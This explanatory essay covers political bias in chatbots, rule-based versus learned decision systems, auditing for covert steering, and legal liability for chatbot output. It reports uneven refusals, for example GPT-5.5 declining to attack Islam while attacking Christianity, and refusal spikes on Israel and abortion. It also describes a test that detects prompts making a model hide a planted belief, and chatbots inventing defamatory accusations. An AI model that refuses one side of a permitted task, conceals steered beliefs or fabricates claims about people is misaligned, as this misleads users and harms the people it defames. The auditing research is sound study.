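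The comparison between companies was also uneven. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82 and Grok 4.3 only 53. Grok may have become less even-handed, or the researchers may have run the test differently from Anthropic.

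Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, also built a more demanding test, in which a model has to argue for and against each topic in 50 paired sets, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines, laws or movements.

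One score measures whether two paired answers match in tone and framing. The other, despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency, averages how helpful each answer is, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could still get 50 per cent. The table compares three companies' models across several tests. Higher numbers are better in every row except the first.

| Measure (%) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
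|---|---|---|---|
| Left-only answers, Washington Post | 80 (GPT-5.5) | 7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40 (Grok 4.3) |
| Even-handedness, Anthropic | 89 (GPT-5) | 97 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 96 (Grok 4) |
| Even-handedness, Phan and colleagues | 90 (GPT-5.5) | 91 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 53 (Grok 4.3) |
| Matching tone, Phan and colleagues | 38.0 (GPT-5.5) | 40.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 25.2 (Grok 4.3) |

GPT-5.5 looks heavily slanted in the first row and fairly balanced in the third. These results are compatible because a model may write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour the left when asked for its own answer. The tone score shows that paired answers differ, but not which side benefits. The score also depends on which topics are treated as equivalent. A developer might defend treating a minority religion with more care than Christianity, but a Christian reader could fairly call that a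 double standard.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3 14B, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward was highest when the answer fell midway between a left-wing and a right-wing sample, and dropped to zero if it was useless. The tone score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and the model's score on Anthropic's test rose from 82 to 98. Training can therefore reduce slant in open answers, although this method defines balance as the midpoint between two samples that another model wrote. Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness was less effective. It made Claude's tone more consistent but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount.

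Chatbots rank differently again when the test doesn't mention political issues. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Gemini strongly favoured figures associated with progressive values and environmentalism, while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. By contrast, American raters had seen Gemini as nearly neutral and Grok as left-leaning. A chatbot can evidently answer a question about abortion carefully and still describe some politicians more favourably than others.

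### Answers in people's own accounts

Most of these tests use a programming interface and a blank conversation. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Even an audit of that size cannot show how ChatGPT answers people when it can draw on their earlier conversations.

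Researchers at Princeton University tested how ChatGPT answered election questions in the last days before the 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The users installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the preliminary results.

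Two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory was on. Answers can vary at random, so the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline. When one of the two answers was given with memory on, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

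These effects are small. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The shift is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel produced, but their users stated their politics in the question, whereas many people's past conversations may contain no clear sign of their political views. An average over 160 people could also hide larger changes for the few who often discuss politics with ChatGPT.

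Even with memory off, a model can often still access a user's name and approximate location. The study therefore measures the effect of memory, not of all the information ChatGPT has about a user.

### Why would the lean be to the left?

In a 2025 study of seven models, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues said the causes of the liberal lean were unclear, and later research has narrowed the possibilities only somewhat. The lean could come from the training data, the people who rate answers during tuning, agreement with experts, training against abusive content, or a combination of these.

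*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) supports the corpus explanation. It classified the political content of public training data and compared it with models' positions on eight policy issues. The skew appeared in three model families with separate corpora, so a single dataset does not explain it. Pretraining corpora also contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training data. But this correlation cannot show how much of the lean would remain with different tuning.

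Barmettler considers tuning the more likely cause and cites earlier research in which base models started near the centre and moved left when developers tuned them. That evidence is weak if the base models' answers did not depend on the questions, as in Liu and colleagues' study, because a model that answers this way will often score near the centre whatever it learned from its corpus.

Barmettler also argues that if the training corpus were responsible, Chinese and Western models would differ, yet they gave similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire in German. But their developers may have used much of the same German web text. Some developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, which The Decoder suggests as a reason for Grok's left-leaning answers.

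Human raters could pass on their own opinions. Earlier research that Barmettler cites found that tuning on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, higher-income Americans. The experiments on tuning with Democratic and Republican answers show that this can happen. To show that it explains a commercial model's political lean, someone would need the company's ratings and information about the raters.

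Comparisons between existing models don't separate the causes of political lean well. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that closed models, whose weights are not public, scored as more culturally progressive than downloadable ones. Closed models may have had more tuning, but many are also larger, and Exler and colleagues found that larger models lean further left.

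Chatbots probably lean left partly because they agree with experts. An accurate summary of the evidence on climate change or vaccines will sound liberal to many Americans. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which training for truthfulness made larger models lean further left. But expert consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because people also saw a left-wing slant on whether the death penalty is just, a question that evidence cannot settle.

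The critic of the Washington Post test proposes another cause. Openly racist text online often appears alongside praise for conservative politicians, so a model trained to avoid abuse may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions. GPT-5.5's different treatment of Islam and Christianity would fit this explanation, but it would also fit simple caution about minorities. The explanation fits less well with research, cited by Barmettler, in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. A direct test would be to tune two copies of a base model, using examples that discourage abuse for only one, and compare their answers on subjects such as taxes.

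The developer's politics poorly explain Grok's lean, since people rated it as left-leaning even though Musk wanted the opposite. Brookings found that Grok was the only chatbot that changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. In the Washington Post test, it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, but on transgender rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on that subject. If so, a company can reverse a model's lean on a single issue without changing most of its other answers.

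## How does a configurable learned system differ from fixed-function software?

If Grok were fixed-function software, its programmers could check whether someone had changed its answers on transgender rights by searching the code for a rule on the subject. A language model may contain no such rule, which makes it harder to inspect and correct. This difficulty matters most when the model makes decisions about people.

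### One application, two systems

Suppose a food benefit has an income limit of $1,200 a month for one person, plus $400 for each additional member of the household. Students qualify only if they work at least 20 hours a week or care for a child under six. A programmer can write these rules as

eligible = [income ≤ 1,200 + 400 × (n − 1)] and [not a student, or hours ≥ 20, or child under 6]

where n is the number of people in the household. A student with a four-year-old daughter applies. She earns $1,550 a month and works 12 hours a week. The limit for two people is $1,600, so her income is low enough. She works too few hours, but her daughter's age satisfies the student rule, so the program accepts her. It will do so however often she applies with the same details.

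An agency could use a fixed-function program to check whether an applicant is eligible, or it could give a language model the rules in plain English, along with her documents, and ask whether she qualifies. The program needs a clerk to enter her work hours, whereas the model can read a letter from her employer. But if the model gives "eligible" a probability of 95 per cent and the software picks an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, it will turn down about one in 20 identical applicants. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, although answers from commercial services can still vary slightly because of how their computers group requests and round numbers.

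A model can also be consistently wrong. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on 225 cases governed by British immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft or an invented insurance policy. Many of the cases involved exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of the 68 spacecraft cases wrong. The researchers ran each of those seven ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times.

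A lawyer can compare the program's condition about young children with the law. A lawyer can read the prompt too, but the answer also depends on the model's weights, which determine how it interprets a phrase such as "care for a child". Applicants usually see neither the program nor the prompt. California's food assistance programme must send them a notice explaining each decision, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this is often the only public explanation of how the rules were applied. A fixed program can fill in the notice from the condition that failed. A language model might write a clearer notice, but its explanation may not match what led to the refusal.

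Reading the program also makes its tests more informative. A reader can see that income matters only through a comparison with the limit, so for a household of two, tests at $1,600 and $1,601 are enough to check how the program treats every income. A model can't be checked this way. Leading models got all 43 of Simpson and colleagues' cases on the English-language requirement right, but within the margin of error, their true accuracy could still have been as low as 91.8 per cent, or about one error in 12. That estimate applies only to cases like the ones tested.

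A test result can also go out of date without the agency knowing. When the researchers repeated their tests in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got all but one of the spacecraft cases right. It had failed all 70 earlier attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model had improved under the same name, but an agency that approved it in March would have been using a different system in April.

If lawmakers reduced the work requirement from 20 hours to 15, a programmer would change one number. Only students who work at least 15 but fewer than 20 hours and have no young child could get a different result. Changing a prompt has less predictable effects. Simpson and colleagues tried to fix Claude's errors by prompting it to consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from 7 to 4, but wrong approvals rose from 0 to 20, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

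When a fixed-function program wrongly refuses a case, a programmer can rerun the case one condition at a time, find the faulty line and correct it. An agency using a language model can reword the prompt, tune the model on more examples or switch to another model. After any of these changes, it has to repeat all its tests, because the model may now get cases wrong that it used to get right.

Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results because their company, Aethis, makes a program that applies written rules. The program matched the expected answers in all 225 cases, but a perfect score was almost guaranteed because those answers came from formal rules of the type it runs. On 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks, it was significantly more accurate than three leading models. On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, both the program and GPT-5.4 scored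 perfectly. Newer models will probably close more of the gap, so written rules have more lasting advantages than accuracy.

Some decisions are also hard to write as rules. Many North American communities use a points system based on a questionnaire to decide which homeless households get help first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank households in St. Louis from the same questionnaires. The rankings differed between runs, between models and from the official scores. Some of the variation between runs may be because the method compared only a random 40 per cent of the possible pairs of households. The points system gives the same score for the same answers, but critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. It did not predict caseworkers' decisions very well either, though it did better than the models.

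An agency can combine a language model with fixed-function software. In Aethis's design, a language model drafts the rules from the law, people check them, and a fixed program applies them. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with American benefit rules in which models turned simple policies into code better than complex ones. Chatbots that answered eligibility questions directly had mixed results, and some confidently gave wrong information.

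*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) proposes combining a language model with human review in SNAP, the main American food assistance programme. A caseworker would make a preliminary decision, the model would look for discrepancies in the file, and a reviewer would check each one. If a payslip contradicts the application form, the reviewer can confirm this without knowing how the model detected it. However, the study only simulated the model's flags, and such a system cannot find income that is missing from the file.

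### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

A program can follow its rules perfectly and still be biased. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, defines a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and distinguishes three types of bias by origin.

Preexisting bias exists in society before anyone builds the system. "Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) gives the example of a 1986 program that encoded the British Nationality Act. Under the Act, a woman was the mother of all her children, but a man was the father only of his legitimate ones, and a faithful program had to repeat this rule. In a language model, links between nurses and women are preexisting bias, and so are the opinions of the people who rate its answers. But nobody can find these biases in the model's weights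 the way a lawyer can find the clause about fathers.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from design decisions. Early airline booking systems could fit only a few flights on a screen, so those at the top of the list had an advantage. Language models show a similar bias when they favour the job candidate listed first.

Emergent bias appears once a system is in use, because society changes or because its users differ from those the designers had in mind. A benefits program with a complicated English form may work well for lawyers but disadvantage recent immigrants who fill it in themselves. Language models are especially prone to emergent bias because deployers use them for many tasks the developer never tested. A model that learned an old benefit rule from thousands of web pages may also still apply it sometimes after the law changes, even if the prompt states the new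 rule.

The three types of bias overlap more in a learned system. For example, a tokenizer may split a name into many tokens because its method favours common words, which is a technical cause. But the name may be uncommon in the corpus because the web contains little text from the people who use it, which is a preexisting cause.

### St George's and Horizon

In the 1980s, a program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London discriminated against women and applicants with non-European names. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to save work and make selection more consistent. He studied how staff chose applicants for interview and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

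The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. Two lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Many admissions staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did had not reported the bias.

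Franglen did by hand roughly what training does automatically, fitting a system to past decisions, including their prejudices. But he wrote explicit rules, so someone who examined them could see that sex and race affected the score, and a programmer could remove both factors. Even so, the rules were in use for years before anyone examined them.

Fixed-function software can be hard to hold to account, as the Post Office's Horizon system shows. Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches across Britain. When it showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, although they insisted that the shortfalls were not real. Hundreds of them were wrongly convicted on the basis of Horizon's figures.

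In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports the court's finding that the system was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. An appendix to the judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs by name and the years they occurred. Such a list is possible because each bug is a specific fault in the software. A similar list for a language model could describe its wrong answers, but usually could not identify what in the weights produced them.

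English law made Horizon's errors harder to challenge. Until the rules changed in 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A sub-postmaster without access to Horizon's internal records would have found it very difficult to provide such evidence. In the same document, the government asked whether the presumption was still suitable and proposed that any reform also cover evidence generated by AI.

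The public inquiry into Horizon has not yet published its full account of what went wrong. Its first volume, from July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation. The inquiry's chair wrote in July 2026 that the other five volumes were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

### Search engines and feeds

Search engines and social media feeds combine written rules with learned parts. A search engine follows a written rule when it looks for an exact phrase, but it may use a learned model to rank the pages it finds. Users can see the results, but not why they are in that order. A chatbot that answers from its weights doesn't give users a list of sources.

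Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in 2023. A neural network predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it or respond in some other way, and a written formula combined the predictions:

score = Σ (weight of each response × predicted probability of that response)

Twitter published a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. If the network predicted a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, those predictions added 0.05 and 0.27 to the post's score. Anyone could see that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. But Twitter did not publish the trained network or its data, so outsiders could not find out why it had predicted 2 per cent for a particular post.

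*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) compares language models to search engines and social media because all three are often proprietary, personalised and variable in output. Those features make a system hard to study even if programmers wrote most of its rules.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Learned systems and fixed-function software differ in secrecy and repeatability only by degree. Horizon's code was as closed to sub-postmasters as ChatGPT's weights are to its users, while anyone can download Llama's weights. A model at zero temperature can give nearly the same answer every time, and a large fixed-function program may behave unpredictably when a connection fails at the wrong moment. Both can also copy past prejudice.

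The main difference in kind is that a person can read the rule in a written program and compare it with the law. A network's weights also determine exactly what it calculates, but a lawyer or programmer can't read them to check the reason for a decision. A test at the income limit therefore reveals a lot about the program but little about the model. For the same reason, a programmer can correct a single condition, whereas tuning a model changes weights that many other answers depend on.

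Research on how models work internally has narrowed this difference without removing it. In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks found a direction in the network that tracked race and reduced the bias by editing it. But they had to find the direction by experiment and then test whether the edit worked.

Ordinary software has settings too, so the difference in configurability is mostly one of degree. A setting in a tax program usually offers a few choices whose effects the programmers defined. A system prompt can contain any sentence, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it, as with the "politically incorrect" instruction given to Grok.

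Differences of degree can matter more to the person affected. The sub-postmasters could not see Horizon's records, and the courts presumed that it worked. Both problems could also arise with a language model, where even full access might not reveal the reason for a decision.

### Comparing one part at a time

Outsiders can sometimes work out where an answer came from by comparing systems that differ in one part. To separate the effects of training data and tuning, a researcher can compare a base model with its tuned version. Suppose the base model assigns criticism of one leader twice the probability of the same criticism of another, and the tuned model assigns it eight times the probability. Tuning has then multiplied the ratio by four, but some of the imbalance was already in the base model.

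This comparison has to use the probabilities of whole sentences, or something similar, because base models often don't answer questions or refuse requests in a meaningful way. It also can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of tuning if earlier tuned models generated some of the pretraining text, as with Qwen2.5.

Asking the same question in a consumer app and through the programming interface helps to separate the model's effects from those of the software around it. If a refusal occurs only in the app, the cause is probably the app's system prompt, a filter or some other added component. If the developer publishes the app's prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude, a researcher can add it to requests sent through the interface. The prompt is the likely cause if the refusal returns; otherwise, a filter becomes more likely. An answer that appears on the screen and then vanishes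 also suggests a filter, because a model cannot withdraw text it has already produced.

The app and the programming interface may not run the same model. Metaxa and Engler point out that services advertising the same model can behave differently because of their filters and other software, and that a phone may run a smaller model than a data centre. The programming interface can also have its own filters. Researchers should therefore record the exact version they use.

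Asking a model the same question in two languages can reveal the influence of text written in one of them, as in the research on Chinese state media. However, the answers can also differ because the model was tuned differently in each language. Comparing answers from different dates can reveal a change in policy, but not whether the developer changed the prompt, the filter or the model.

### Searching an open corpus

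When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for possible sources of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and shows the documents that contain them.

The tool searches several trillion tokens in seconds because its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can find a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating with the remaining half. About 42 steps are enough for four trillion positions.

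A match shows only that the model could have learned a phrase from a document. The phrase may occur in hundreds of other places, or the model may have put it together from common words. The method is therefore most useful for distinctive wording, such as a government slogan, and much less useful for a stereotype, which a model learns from many different sentences.

### A statistical test for steering

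A language model's answers vary at random, so a difference between Monday's and Friday's answers may be due to chance. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test by Levin and colleagues to check whether a change is larger than chance would explain. The test requires only the model's answers.

An auditor first asks a set of questions on a topic several times each and saves the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again. Another program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the vectors for each date. The auditor then calculates

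s = cos(average vector on date 1, average vector on date 2)

where a lower value of s means that the two sets of answers are less alike. To find out how low s could be by chance, the auditor mixes the answers to each question from both dates, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates s again. After many such shuffles,

p = number of shuffles with similarity at or below s / total number of shuffles

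If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a similarity at least as low as the real one, p is 0.012. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the change counts as statistically significant.

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by editing system prompts. In one experiment, they told a model that it was a Christian who believed that the Bible is true. In another, they told it to believe a conspiracy theory, such as one about spying on Trump's 2016 campaign, and to let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general. The table shows how often the test correctly reported whether there was a change.

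| Simulated change | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | 100 | 99 | 98 |

The test was also right in all 50 trials with Grok 4's much longer published prompt, but the 37 trials that changed the prompt all used the same edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook.

These figures show that the test detects changes well, but not that it recognises ideology. In the trials without steering, the prompt stayed the same, so the researchers never checked how the test responds to a harmless edit. They acknowledge that earlier work found it could detect even typing errors in a prompt. When the test flags a change, people or an established political test should therefore examine how the answers differ.

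Running the test often also produces false alarms. With a limit of 0.05, an auditor who checks 100 topics a week would expect about five alarms even if nothing had changed. Dividing the limit by 100 would reduce this to one every 20 weeks, but small changes would be harder to detect, and estimating such low values of p would take many more shuffles. The test also needs a baseline from before the steering began, because if a developer has steered a model since its release, its answers may look stable.

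### The case for continuous monitoring

Chatbots' models and prompts change without notice, and researchers cannot go back and put new questions to last month's version. Answers also disappear, and both the software around a model and a user's history can affect what it says. Metaxa and Engler therefore argue, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that one-off audits are not enough and that researchers should put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers.

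Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, queries models on hundreds of social topics each week. In August 2025, it found signs that GPT-4.1 was refusing more requests related to Israel. A month later, while Texas lawmakers were debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler suggest that such changes may reflect company policy but say they do not prove it. The changes could also be due to chance, because with hundreds of topics, refusals on some of them will jump in any given week.

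They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Even then, results for a single prompt are rough. If a model refuses a request 30 per cent of the time, the standard error over 20 attempts is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. Averaging over many prompts on the same topic gives a more precise figure, but it adds to the cost. An auditor who put 300 prompts to five models in three languages, 20 times each, would need 90,000 answers a week, or about 4.7 million a year.

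Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to make this research cheaper, foundations and universities to share the necessary systems, and lawmakers to protect auditors from being sued for doing it. Their case for monitoring is strongest for sudden changes, such as the one to the America.gov chatbot, which a yearly audit could miss. Monitoring works less well for personalised answers, because a blank test account has no history. The study of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms avoided this problem by using volunteers' own accounts, but that is harder to keep up for years and raises privacy questions.

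### What closed models prevent

Outsiders cannot make the most informative comparisons on most leading commercial models. They lack access to the base model, which they need to measure what tuning changed, and to the corpus, which they need to search for the source of a phrase. Metaxa and Engler cite Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that companies have become less open about their models.

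An outsider can often show that a model treats two requests differently, or that its answers changed on a certain date, but not why. A developer could investigate Claude's refusal to write a pamphlet against the king of Thailand by switching off the filter, then removing the system prompt, then testing checkpoints from before and after each stage of tuning. It could also train small models with and without particular documents to see whether those documents affect the answers. To explain a past change, the developer would need to have kept the old versions of the filter, system prompt and model.

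Even these experiments might not identify a single cause. Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of such requests when its training includes neither cautious tuning nor text that associates Thailand with danger. Adding the text alone leaves the rate at 5 per cent, adding the tuning alone raises it to 10, and adding both raises it to 60. Of the 55-point increase, 50 points occur only when both are present. Removing either one would prevent most of the refusals, so both the data and the tuning are causes.

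## Who is legally responsible for a biased or steered answer?

A court may have to decide who pays for a harmful answer even if no experiment can separate the effects of the training data from those of the tuning. The outcome depends mainly on the kind of harm. People can sue over a false accusation, a lost job or an injury, but different rules apply to each. If a chatbot leans left or right without defaming or injuring anyone, usually nobody can claim damages.

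### Four parties to an answer

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to screen CVs, and the model marks down a woman because she belongs to a women's chess club. At least four parties contributed to that result.

| Party | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the training text | Very little, since most wrote for human readers | Almost nothing, because one page hardly changes a model |
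| Developer | That the model would learn some stereotypes, but not every place they would appear | Choose other data, tune and test the model, warn customers |
| Deployer | That a hiring tool might treat groups differently | Test it on matched CVs, change the prompt, leave the decision to a person |
| User (the recruiter) | That any single rating might be wrong | Read the CV before rejecting her |

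The division of responsibility depends on the case. A deployer that secretly gives a chatbot a partisan system prompt can foresee the slant better than the developer, and the user may have no way of knowing about it. A government that scripts newspaper articles to influence models would be an unusual author because it would intend the effect.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Helen Nissenbaum called this division of responsibility the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability she described in 1996. The other three are excusing errors as inevitable bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies all four to machine learning, and they also fit language models. A developer can call a false accusation a "hallucination", a deployer can say that the chatbot wrote it, and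 both can point to a disclaimer.

Blame is hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm, because we normally blame people for harm that their own act or carelessness caused. The invented model refused 60 per cent of requests only when it had both cautious tuning and text linking Thailand with danger. The team that chose the text and the team that did the tuning could each say that their own work was harmless without the other's.

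The usual reply is that sharing a task does not make each team's blame small. If either team could have found the problem with a reasonable test, both may be at fault. Courts can also hold each party liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves. That helps the victim, but in an ordinary negligence case the victim must still show that at least one party was careless.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes the more radical argument that a learning machine's maker and operator cannot be morally responsible or liable for what it does, because they cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour. This would apply even if one person had built the whole machine. Since we traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, he argues that society must either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional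 ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

A developer can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the exact sentence that causes it. Nobody at Google could have known which crime its model would falsely attribute to a particular person, but every developer knows that models sometimes make such errors, and people still decide to release them. The law can also require a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless.

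These replies are more convincing about liability than about moral responsibility. If a developer tests a model carefully and it still causes a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect, a court may order compensation even though there may be no one to blame, as can happen with ordinary accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree, with the gap growing as people lose direct control. On that reading, the gap is wide for an association learned from millions of pages and narrow for an instruction someone typed into a system prompt.

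### Does a written policy narrow the gap?

A written output policy makes a company's intent easier to establish when the harmful answer follows from the policy. If a deployer tells a chatbot to argue against affirmative action, the prompt shows what the company wanted, and nobody needs to look for an explanation in the model's weights. xAI's instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims is a harder case. It shows that xAI chose to take a risk, but not that it wanted the antisemitic posts that followed.

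A policy against a bias can help either side in court. OpenAI forbids its models to give a student named Maria a lower mark than one named Mike for the same proof. If a model did so, OpenAI could cite the rule as evidence that it had not wanted the result, while Maria's lawyer could cite it as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, and ask how well the company had tested for it.

Policies do not help much with biases that their writers never considered, and models follow them only approximately. Companies may also publish less if claimants quote their policies against them. But a dated policy, together with the prompts and test results from the same period, gives a court something to examine besides the model.

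### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered whether an airline was liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this after the trip.

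Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one page more than another.

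The decision clearly rejects the argument that the computer, rather than the company, is responsible. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt could also point to a specific false statement and a measurable loss, neither of which a customer who received a politically slanted answer would have.

The airline's argument might be stronger if an AI system could be a legal person. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). Victims would gain little from suing such a firm if it had no money, so the rules on its assets or insurance would matter more than its legal status.

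### False accusations

Defamation liability depends on whether the defendant communicated a damaging falsehood about someone, and usually also on how careless or dishonest the defendant was. In the United States, public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard suits a newspaper, where a reporter writes the sentence and an editor approves it, better than a chatbot, where nobody at the developer reads an answer before the user does.

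The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun rights group (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*). A Georgia judge refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*), but OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence.

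The court found that, in the circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had shown that ChatGPT displayed warnings about its accuracy. Walters argued that the company had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. The court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this answer would probably be false, not just that the company knew ChatGPT made errors.

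The activist Robby Starbuck has tried to close that gap by giving the companies notice. He first sued Meta, claiming its chatbot had falsely said he was at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement set no legal precedent. He then sued Google for $15 million over 22 outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

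On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. Starbuck says he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible for the model read them and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

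Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's output about itself, which allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike and stated that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on this output. Adams replied that the output might be true, and that this was enough before either side had gathered evidence.

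The confession is unreliable evidence, like any other account a model gives of itself. The letters are far more useful because they have dates and recipients. Starbuck would still have to show which people at Google were responsible and what they knew, because a company's collective knowledge is not enough.

The two rulings do not conflict. Walters also survived the first attempt to dismiss his case and then lost, so Starbuck's success so far is weak evidence that he will win. Google's disclaimers may still help it, but the judge would not consider them without knowing their wording or who saw them. The law also differs between states. Google described the Georgia ruling as requiring the recipient to believe the falsehood, which Delaware does not require.

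### Platform immunity and generated text

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

Under that wording, immunity probably does not cover a new sentence written by a company's own model. A developer could argue that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. That argument is fairly strong when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much weaker when it makes up both an accusation and its source, as Starbuck alleges happened.

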